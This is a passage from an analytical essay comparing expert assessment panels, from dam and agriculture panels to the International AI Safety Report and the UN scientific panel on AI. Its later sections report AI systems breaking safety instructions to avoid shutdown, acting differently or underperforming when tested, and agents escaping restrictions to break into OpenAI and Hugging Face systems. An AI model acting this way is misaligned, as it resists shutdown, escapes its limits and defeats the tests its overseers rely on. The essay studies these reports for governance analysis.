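The complaint about the text was stronger. *Deserting the hungry?* (2008), an editorial in *Nature*, said that the draft summary gave more space to biotechnology's risks than to its benefits, and called the draft's treatment of the subject "over-cautious and unbalanced". The editors still thought the companies were wrong to leave. They noted that most agricultural scientists agreed biotechnology could not end hunger by itself. They also noted that a report for Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, had left biotechnology out of its seven main recommendations, even though one of Africa's strongest advocates of the technology had helped write the report.

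Later evidence suggests that the IAASTD panel was too doubtful about the benefits of genetically modified crops. Its final summary said that yields varied widely, with gains of 10–33% in some places and losses in others. In 2014 the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that the crops had raised yields by 22% on average and farmers' profits by 68%, with larger gains in developing countries. These figures may overstate the crops' effect, because farmers who adopt a new seed early may be better farmers anyway, and much of the research came out after 2008, too late for the panel to use. Still, assessing benefits and risks together did not bias the panel towards the technology, which is what critics of combined assessments usually fear.

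Governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the result, and 58 eventually did. Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve the summary and recorded their reservations in an annex. Canada wanted a more balanced and objective analysis in places. *Food Fight*, an article on why the assessment failed, goes further and says that "key governments repudiated the final report". Biotechnology may not have been the only objection. All three countries grew genetically modified crops, but so did Brazil, China and India, which approved the text. The three objecting countries were also major food exporters, and the authors had warned that poor countries could harm their own farmers by opening their markets too early.

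Approval had little effect. CropLife did not endorse the final report, according to *IAASTD Report Calls for Radical Change in Agriculture* (2008), published by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops. Governments did not renew the assessment.

### Why did one panel hold together?

The 12 named dam commissioners travelled, heard witnesses and argued together for two and a half years, and any who resigned would have had to explain why in public. The companies in IAASTD were participants in a project with hundreds of authors and could leave without a public statement. The commissioners also had a narrower question and could measure their answers against the builders' targets. IAASTD's question was what kind of farming the world should have, and better data on yields could not have settled it.

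The commissioners' agreement did not spread far beyond the commission. Lindahl signed the report, but the main associations of dam engineers and hydropower companies still complained that it undervalued dams. The commissioners had changed their minds partly by listening to each other, an experience that people who only read the report did not share. With IAASTD, by contrast, governments negotiated the summary themselves, and most accepted the text even though several of the companies had walked away from it.

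In both cases the technology's promoters said the panel had made too much of the harms. Opponents of dams also said the dam panel had been too lenient. Criticism from both sides doesn't prove that a panel got it right, though panels sometimes treat it as proof, because both sides can also attack a report that is wrong. The comparisons with builders' targets and later harvests are much better evidence of whether the panels were right.

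### Dangers that neither side came to discuss

The panels could make these comparisons because the dams existed and farmers had been growing modified crops since 1996. Neither panel had to assess the risk of an unprecedented global catastrophe, so neither case shows whether a mixed group would agree on that risk or estimate it accurately.

Dams can cause regional catastrophes, though, and the World Commission on Dams' treatment of that risk is a reason for caution. In August 1975 a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in central China, killing at least 26,000 people and possibly several times as many. The commission devoted about two pages of its performance review to dam safety. It reported that 2.2% of dams built before 1950 had failed, and fewer than 0.5% of those built since. That section named three American failures, the worst of which killed 125 people, but did not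 mention Banqiao.

A failure rate counts every dam collapse equally, however much land it floods. The commissioners had no obvious motive to play down the danger, since emphasizing it would have strengthened the opponents' case. More probably, the two sides had come to argue about displaced people, rivers and money, and no member had made collapse a central concern. A panel on AI whose members represent the sides in existing disputes over jobs, copyright and access could neglect an unprecedented danger for the same reason, even if all of them were honest and the final text was unanimous.

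## What does the International AI Safety Report gain and lose by covering only risks?

The World Commission on Dams said little about dam collapse, probably because its members had come to argue about other issues. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, starts from the dangers. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which concentrated on advanced AI and extreme risks. The UN, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, were already working on how to share AI's benefits, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British security think tank.

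### One chair with the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules that give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition. He appoints the writers, more than 30 in 2026, and a group of senior advisers. The countries invited to Bletchley Park each nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, as do the UN, the European Union and the OECD. Panel members comment on drafts but do not approve them. If they can't agree, Bengio decides, and a member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix. The UK government said the IPCC's practice helped inspire these rules, but they don't include the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments.

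For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read the early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations then reviewed a combined draft, and the writers used the comments they thought appropriate. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, run the secretariat. Britain has promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find it a long-term home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

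Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the panel worked for Sony. The report also put an asterisk beside every reference that came from an AI company or mostly from its employees. Bengio then invited companies to submit evidence, since they do much of the research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the 2025 reviewers, was not listed as a reviewer in 2026.

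The UK government says that neither industry nor governments influenced the content, but the writers accepted some of the reviewers' comments. It would be more accurate to say that no company or government had a veto.

### What each edition covered

The UK government's interim report states that it does not aim to assess "all possible societal impacts" of general-purpose AI, including its benefits. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2025) repeated this and added that AI usually helps people and organisations to be more effective. The 2026 report (Bengio et al., 2026) again acknowledged "significant benefits" in healthcare, research and education, but covered only emerging risks.

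The interim report's scope included one kind of benefit, the use of AI to reduce the risks of AI. Using AI to find software flaws before attackers do would therefore count, but using it to find tumours would not.

| | Interim, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts involved | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Countries that nominated panel members | 30 | 30 | 29 |
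| Companies that reviewed drafts | None | 14 | 18 |
| Risks with their own section | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Pages on biological and chemical risks | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Pages on loss of control | 3 | 10 | 8 |

The International AI Safety Report 2026 dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap in AI research between countries, and added one on human autonomy. Bengio had said in the interim report that he wanted to cover the global "AI divide" in more detail, and the 2025 edition had a section on it. Dropping it removed the section closest to the concerns of countries without an AI industry.

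The 2026 edition dropped these subjects without giving catastrophic risks more space. Its sections on biological risks and loss of control both became shorter, though the page counts are only a rough guide because layouts differ. Cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control together still grew from 30% to 43% of the pages on individual risks.

### Ireland's objection

Ciarán Seoighe, of Science Foundation Ireland, was the only one of the interim report's 32 panel members to have objections printed in it. He worried that its general tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report described AI's future as undecided, but thought its language could suggest that "the outlook for humanity is bleak no matter what steps are taken". He thought this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

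Pouget and colleagues mention this dissent when discussing the report's exclusion of benefits, but Seoighe did not ask for benefits to be included. In a separate note, he asked for more on AI's effects on education, democracy and the spread of information, and on how regulation could reduce the harm. He called the lack of material on human rights assessments a "significant omission", and he wanted the report to sound less hopeless about the risks and remedies.

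A report on risks alone can meet that objection. The interim report had about 15 pages on reducing risks and 27 on the risks themselves. The 2026 edition had a chapter of about 50 pages on each. Bengio's team may have had other reasons for the change.

At the IPCC, a delegate with Seoighe's view could have delayed approval of a sentence until the others changed it. Bengio's interim report kept its wording and published the objection as well. Neither full edition has a separate section for dissents, so readers can't tell whether the panel members had come to agree or had not asked for their objections to appear.

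### The United States drops out

The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, is the one country missing from the 2026 list of nominating governments. A US Commerce Department official served on the panel for both earlier editions, and the UK government's updated list of Bengio's advisers in July 2025 still included Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department. In February 2026 Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

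The US Commerce Department did not explain the decision when a journalist asked. It had earlier told its own AI testing centre to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). An administration with these priorities might well dislike a report that covers only risks.

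However, the United States has also opposed efforts with a broader scope. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, it opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Those initiatives included the Dialogue, which receives reports from a UN panel on AI that covers opportunities as well as risks. The administration has not ruled out all cooperation on risks. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) describes a State Department official who opposed frameworks from international bodies but saw value in working with allies on particular harms.

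The administration therefore seems to object to international bodies more than to the subject of risk, and a chapter on benefits would probably not have kept it on the panel. Washington was also becoming more isolated on risk. In September 2026, President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that contrasted even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

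The American decision did not delay the 2026 edition, because no government has to approve the text. But panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and nobody now does that in the United States. In June 2026 policy advisers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the report, and several wanted Canada and other "middle powers" to set limits on AI without the United States or China. One of them conceded that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The report has kept the support of 29 governments, but it may still have little effect on the companies it is mostly about.

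### Speed and independence

Bengio's team produced the interim report in about six months. Writing of the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and it came out less than eight weeks later. Between those dates, OpenAI announced that a model called o3 had done far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note explaining what the results could mean for the risks. By contrast, an IPCC author would have to go back to 195 governments to add a finding to an approved summary.

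Yearly editions soon proved too slow as well. The team published an update on capabilities, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that October, and one on safeguards in November, which Australia's Department of Industry republished as *Second key update* (2025). The team argued that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", according to *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview in the AI newsletter Transformer. In the year between the two full editions, AI agents went from reliably completing coding tasks that take a programmer under 10 minutes to completing ones that take about half an hour. The best models can now complete much longer tasks.

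The narrow scope probably explains only part of this speed. The UN panel on AI, which has a much broader remit, published its preliminary report about five months after the General Assembly appointed its members. Neither body has to negotiate its text with governments, and that may save more time than leaving out benefits does.

Independence from governments also makes it easier to write about uncertain futures. Pouget and colleagues predicted in 2024 that independent scientists could publish forecasts and scenarios that governments would be tempted to fight over. The 2026 edition included both, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. It described as plausible that progress up to 2030 could stall, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Government delegates who spent four days debating the words "tipping points"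 in a chapter title might not have approved the acceleration scenario without changes.

This independence means the report relies on its chair. Bengio has publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and he also decides which risks the report covers and who writes about them. In interviews he separates his statements as chair from his statements as a researcher, but readers who distrust his views as a researcher may not. Several of the 2026 writers also worked for organisations that mainly study severe risks, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI, as one would expect given the report's remit.

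Bengio has limited the problem by including people who disagree with him. The senior advisers in 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, who shares his fears, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the report's writers.

### Too alarmed or too cautious?

Yann LeCun is the most prominent scientific opponent of Bengio's warnings. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Hinton, and has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. A body that looks only for danger may also overestimate it, and critics have accused the WHO's cancer agency of this.

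The 2025 edition contains some evidence against that charge. Bengio, the report's chair, wrote in his note on o3 that he was among the experts who had recently thought one of the model's results was out of reach, so he had underestimated how fast the technology was improving. This is a single case, and it concerns what AI can do. How much harm AI causes is much harder to check. The interim report says researchers disagreed about how likely loss of control and AI-enabled biological attacks were.

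Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that the 2025 International AI Safety Report was too narrow and expressed too little alarm at its own findings. The report had concluded that the best technical safeguards still had serious limitations and offered none of the guarantees that other safety-critical industries expect. Dobbe thought this should make policymakers rethink how they approach safety. He also pointed out that the report listed risks without explaining how they were chosen or whether the list was complete.

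Dobbe works in system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. On this view, a part can work exactly as specified and still cause a disaster, as the Boeing 737 MAX's software did. Dobbe concluded that a general-purpose model cannot be safe in itself, because its safety depends on where and how people use it, and called "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

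Bengio's team listed Dobbe as an informal reviewer of the next edition. Its chapter on managing risk covers institutions and society's resilience as well as technical methods, which partly meets what he wanted. But that edition also covers fewer risks than the one before.

Bengio told Transformer that the public pays too little attention to how AI could help companies build monopolies or politicians tighten their hold on power, but the edition of the report he was launching had dropped its section on market concentration.

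### What the report leaves to others

Bengio's note on o3 also shows the main drawback of covering only risks. He wrote that policymakers would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of new AI systems before much evidence was available. His report helps them assess only the risks, so they must look elsewhere for information on the benefits, often to the companies that sell the systems. Pouget and colleagues warned that leaving out the benefits would frustrate governments more worried about missing out on AI than about its dangers, including China, France and many low-income countries.

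The governments that support the report have been shifting their attention from AI's risks towards its benefits. The summits at which Bengio's team presents it began as the AI Safety Summit and became the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes the G7 as having scaled back its safety concerns in favour of talk about prosperity. The 2026 edition's foreword by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, headed "Enabling equitable access to AI for all", calls for fair access to computing power and data, subjects the report had mostly left to others.

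China, France and India all still nominated panel members in 2026, so their interest in AI's benefits has not led them to withdraw. But nominating an adviser takes a government very little effort, and it is weak evidence that ministers use the report in their decisions.

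## How has the UN panel combined AI's opportunities and risks?

The summits where Bengio's team presents its risk report have turned towards AI's benefits, and governments that want benefits and risks covered in one document can now look to the UN panel. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the panel's 40 members to assess existing research on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts". Each year they must write one summary report that gives governments evidence for policy decisions without recommending any. They can also publish thematic briefs when they think it necessary. The co-chairs can hear governments' views at the Assembly up to twice a year, but governments do not approve what the panel writes.

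### The limits of the mandate

The resolution covers only civilian AI. In June 2025 the draft before the UN General Assembly limited the resolution to the non-military domain but did not mention the panel's work. By 17 July negotiators had extended the limit to the panel's activities, and the General Assembly kept that wording.

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI interpreted its remit as excluding autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. The panel can therefore ask whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it would help a state's weapons programme, which would have more money and better laboratories.

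The panel's future is also uncertain. At its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel. The panel's first comprehensive report is due a few months before that. Members who want the panel to survive have a reason not to upset a majority of governments. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio said at the launch of the preliminary report that member states had asked him and Ressa many questions about the gap between countries with and without advanced AI when they met on 19 June. Any pressure from that majority would probably lead the panel to say more about access to AI, and only indirectly to say less about catastrophe.

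### A vote on the members

In August 2025 no country asked for a vote on the resolution that set the panel's remit. In February 2026 the United States asked for a vote on the panel's 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews (2026). The other 72 UN members did not vote.

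The United States called the panel "an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Inquirer reports that the US representative also complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel's members. Neither complaint was about the panel covering opportunities and risks together.

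Countries that supported the panel wanted different things from it. China asked it to treat capacity-building (helping countries that lack AI skills and computing power) as a "core issue". Britain said that governments would use the reports widely only if they trusted the panel's independence and rigour. Ukraine worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

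### Employers, donors and staff

The resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. It does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. The preliminary report lists the members by name and country but not by employer, so readers have to look up who has worked in the industry. Joëlle Barral has led research at Google DeepMind, and Silvio Savarese at the software company Salesforce. Maximilian Nickel has been a researcher at Meta, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business.

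The Assembly barred only UN employees from the panel and allowed at most two members from any one employer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended a stricter rule that excluded anyone with direct ties to industry or government from the main committee. Up to three experts with industry ties could have joined each working group. The panel could then have used their knowledge without giving them a vote on the final text, much as Barbara Mintzes had suggested for the WHO's advisers on influenza.

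A week after the panel's preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report left open how the panel's independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated". Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism did not come from someone who wanted it to fail.

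The panel has some protection from outside influence. Its members are UN "experts on mission", who promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Three United Nations University staff helped with drafting and editing, but answered to the panel on matters of substance. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a charitable fund set up by the founder of eBay. The resolution also invites companies to contribute, but the panel lists no AI company among its donors and does not give the amounts donated.

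Its staff have closer ties to the promotion of AI than its donors do. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, coordinates the secretariat. The report names nine rapporteurs from UN bodies but does not describe what they did. Three came from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, two from the human rights office, two from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and one each from the peacekeeping department and the industrial development agency. The ITU runs the yearly AI for Good summit, which promotes uses of AI for development. The ITU, UNESCO and Gill's office had also helped review the candidates for the panel.

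None of this amounts to a dual mandate, because the 40 members had the final say and have no obligation to the ITU's summit. If the staff did influence the text, it shows more in what the panel wrote about the UN than in what it wrote about AI. The panel called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. It suggested that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, might help poorer countries. It also assumed that the UN is the foremost forum for risks that cross borders. These judgements may all be right, but experts with no link to the UN might have compared the alternatives at more length.

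### What the preliminary report found

The members first met in March 2026 and published on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half. The panel planned to consult outside experts more widely after publication, whereas Bengio's team sent drafts of the risk report to companies, civil society groups and outside specialists before publishing it.

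The panel defines balance as a matter of how its members judge data, so the definition does not require them to give benefits and risks equal space. In the sentence after this definition, before presenting any evidence, they call the potential benefits "enormous". They also say they cover only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, so they choose which ones to include.

They divided their findings into seven domains:

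- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

The second is mostly about benefits. The fourth contains most of the panel's findings on catastrophic risks and also covers carbon emissions and electronic waste.

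The benefits the panel describes are specific and often conditional. AI has screened more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and saved the sight of thousands, but only because clinics were already there to treat them. In a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Türkiye, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and those with a tutor that gave hints did 127% better. On a later test taken without AI, the chatbot group did worse than students who had never had it, while the group with the hint-giving tutor largely avoided this drop. The panel was more hesitant about the economy, since forecasts of AI's contribution to growth differ by a factor of ten or more.

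Most of the best-documented benefits come from task-specific systems, such as the retinopathy screening and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The catastrophic risks the panel describes come mainly from general-purpose systems, especially agents that act with little supervision. A health minister could therefore buy the screening tool without accepting the risks of the agents. The panel writes that task-specific AI is easier to govern where the stakes are high, but it does not apply this distinction in its account of the catastrophic risks.

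Cybersecurity is the clearest exception, because the same ability produces both the benefit and the danger. In spring 2026 a model from Anthropic found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. An attacker with the same model could have exploited those flaws. Cybersecurity is the strongest case in the report for having one group of experts assess both, since a group that studied only attacks would miss the repairs, and without studying attacks it would not see why Anthropic restricted access to the model.

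The evidence on loss of control comes largely from laboratories. AI systems there have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and some can tell when researchers are testing them and behave differently. The panel concludes that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. On biological weapons, its members wrote that studies show that AI lowers the expertise needed to develop and use engineered organisms, but they listed the size of the risk among the questions they could not yet answer.

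### Two accounts of the same dangers

The International AI Safety Report had covered both subjects five months earlier. Comparing the passages shows what changed when assessors also had to cover benefits, though other things changed too.

| Subject | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "loss of control" | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | Not defined |
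| How close it is | Current systems lack the abilities needed, but are improving in relevant areas | The risk "grows significantly" as agents gain autonomy, and current oversight cannot manage it adequately |
| Worst outcome | Some experts take human extinction seriously | "Catastrophic outcomes", not described |
| Help with biological weapons | Models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions | AI is lowering the expertise needed |
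| Main uncertainty | How far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still stop people | How large the risk is, and what conditions could lead to a deliberate pandemic |
| Space | 8 pages on loss of control, 7 on biological and chemical risks | A few paragraphs on loss of control, a few sentences on biological risks |

The panel was blunter about control than the risk report, leaving out its reassurance that today's systems could not yet escape human control. The omission may reflect the views of the panel's members, or how quickly models improved in the months between the two reports. It may also be an effect of brevity, because the panel had only one paragraph for the subject and little room for qualifications. The panel's passage would alarm a minister more than the risk report's but tell them less about the danger, since it neither defines loss of control nor describes its consequences.

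The panel was vaguer about biology. The risk report's most concrete evidence was that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also cited a test in which one model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. The panel mentioned neither. It reported that developers had begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, but did not connect this to biology.

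The UN panel also lists loss of control in the same sentence as bias, deception and sycophancy, which is the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. Sycophancy has contributed to deaths, according to the panel, so it belongs on the list. But the sentence doesn't indicate that loss of control might be irreversible for everybody.

### The brief on losing control

In July the panel said that its thematic briefs might cover the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, but its first was about an incident involving AI agents. Over the summer, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got round their restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel published the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, as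 world leaders gathered in New York.

This time the panel defined loss of control, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". That bar is lower than the risk report's, and so closer to being met, because people could be unable to reliably stop a system and still regain control of it later.

The brief's main conclusion is that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable agents. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel accepted that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It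 was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing, because safeguards might then fail once agents understood them.

The panel did not estimate the likelihood or timing of a severe loss of control, and added that this uncertainty was not evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as reporting incidents and layering safeguards, as options rather than recommendations. It also mentioned human extinction, which the preliminary report had not, and said that some experts find it plausible and others highly unlikely.

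### Did the wider remit soften the warnings?

Pouget and colleagues predicted in 2024 that a UN process might dilute findings on risk, and Ressa's account of how the preliminary report was written gives them some support. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, they build towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Brysse and her colleagues described something similar among climate scientists.

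However, Ressa was describing the effect of seeking agreement, and 40 people with equally varied views would also have had to seek it if they had covered only risks. She may also have overstated the constraint. She called the text the minimum that all the members agreed on, but according to the report, no member is expected to endorse every point.

The published texts do not show that the panel generally softened its account of the risks. In July it was blunter than the risk report about control, and in September it used its first brief to examine that subject in more depth. Its passages on biological weapons are weaker, but the military exclusion and the six weeks of writing could explain this as well as the wider remit could. The wider remit did leave less space for individual risks. Loss of control was one of nine points in the July report's section on AI agents, and the panel gave it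 a separate document only after a real incident. Waiting for an incident is a serious drawback for other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, if nobody could learn from the first one.

All of this is a weak test, because many of the same people worked on both reports. Besides Bengio, Schölkopf and Ludermir, panel member Hoda Heidari helped write the interim edition of the risk report in 2024. Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the group that advised on it, where Gill represented the UN. Bengio has publicly warned of extinction, and a panel he leads would probably issue warnings whatever its remit. Even so, he has less power over the panel than over the risk report, where he can settle disagreements himself, so the panel's other members must have accepted the warnings too. The present members' terms end in February 2029, and a panel under co-chairs without Bengio's views would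 be a better test.

### What critics and governments made of it

Headlines about the July report differed in emphasis. *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, in Hong Kong's The Standard, gave both sides equal weight, while *UN Panel Warns Unchecked AI Progress Could Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2026), on the working-life site Allwork.Space, mentioned only the danger. On its web page for the report, the panel gives a "central warning" that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, but names no central benefit.

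The most detailed criticism has been that the panel describes AI without the people who make it. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as pursuing "human-defined objectives". *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces how later definitions dropped the reference to humans, until the panel described machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this wording reflects Bengio's concern with systems behaving in ways their designers did not expect, and that it draws attention away from AI companies. He also notes that the panel tends to illustrate harms with large language models and benefits with other kinds of AI.

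Salvaggio is right about the definition, but the panel discusses companies at length in the body of the report. It wrote that private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and that decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a similar charge against the September brief. They argued that OpenAI's agents did what their builders had set them up to do, because a harmful shortcut was the logical route for agents with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. The panel, they said, should therefore have concentrated on the company's legal liability, which gives enough reason to act without relying on a disputed story about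 extinction. They also objected to phrases that attribute motives to software, such as the claim that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward.

Both explanations can be true, since a company can be negligent and also have trained a system that finds harmful shortcuts nobody chose. Liability works well for break-ins like this one, where the victims can sue and the company can pay. It works less well for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed what any company owns, a point the brief also makes. In 1957, reactor companies wanted the American government to limit their liability for the same reason.

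These critics thought the panel gave too much weight to the dangers of AI itself, but they did not say it neglected the benefits. Others wanted it to be more alarmed. Before the panel had published anything, Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026) complained that it lacked focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, and on the threat this might pose to human survival. The September brief addresses part of that complaint.

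Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credited the panel with confronting the concentration of AI in a few companies, but faulted it for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control. The Assembly had told the panel not to recommend policies, so this is an objection to the mandate. Reporters raised the same objection at the launch, and one pointed out that decades of describing climate change had not stopped it. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example.

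Scientific assessment and policy advice are hard to keep apart in practice. Guterres, who launched the report with the co-chairs, immediately drew a policy lesson from it, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel itself wrote that AI agents represent a change that "demands action". Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments need assessments that fit political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He writes that institutions that fail to balance these needs "lose authority and wither".

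Some readers thought the panel had so far succeeded in combining opportunities and risks. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai said the report's true value lay in how quickly experts from different countries had reached broad consensus. That consensus does not oblige anyone to act, though. On 6 July, as governments met in Geneva to discuss the report, PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argued that the UN deals only with the consequences of advanced AI and has no oversight of the companies that build it.

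## Can benefits and catastrophic risks be weighed together?

The UN panel described AI's benefits and dangers in one report but did not try to work out which were greater. Governments can't avoid the question, because letting a company release a powerful system means accepting some chance of disaster in return for something useful. The comparison is hard because experts learn about the benefits and the worst dangers in different ways, and two people who agree on all the evidence can still want different things.

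### How experts learn about each

Researchers can measure many of AI's benefits while people are using it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an assistant in a national health app that was right 93% of the time in initial triage, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. In some fields, AI has cut the work of screening scientific papers by roughly 60%. Others can check such results by repeating the studies.

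The evidence is weaker for larger claims about AI's economic effects. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel concluded that nobody can yet say with confidence whether time saved on particular tasks produces economy-wide growth.

Because experts can't run trials of catastrophes, they test what AI models can do, compare AI with older dangers such as nuclear reactors and pandemics, and make forecasts. Tests can identify a hazard, but experts mostly have to judge for themselves how likely it is to cause harm. The tests are also becoming less reliable. The panel reports that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that a model that detects it is being tested for dangerous abilities may score lower than it could.

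This is the "evidence dilemma" that both AI reports describe. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early can lock in rules that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel puts more stress on the danger of waiting. The dilemma is much milder for benefits. A government that waits for proof that an AI tutor works loses a few years of better lessons but can still buy the tutor later. If it waits for proof that a system can help start a pandemic, that proof may come only from an actual pandemic.

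### When would the gamble pay?

The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Suppose that deploying an AI system brings a gain *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it causes a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is *p*. The average result is

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*,

which is positive only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose a decision could lead either to a gain of 5% of the world's yearly output or to a loss of 1,000%, which is ten years' output. The decision breaks even on average if the chance of the loss is 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. A government that declines because it believes the chance is 5%, when it is really 0.1%, gives up an average gain of about 4% of a year's output. A government that goes ahead because it believes the chance is 0.1%, when it is really 5%, takes an average loss of about 45%.

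| Gain | Loss | Deployment pays on average if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

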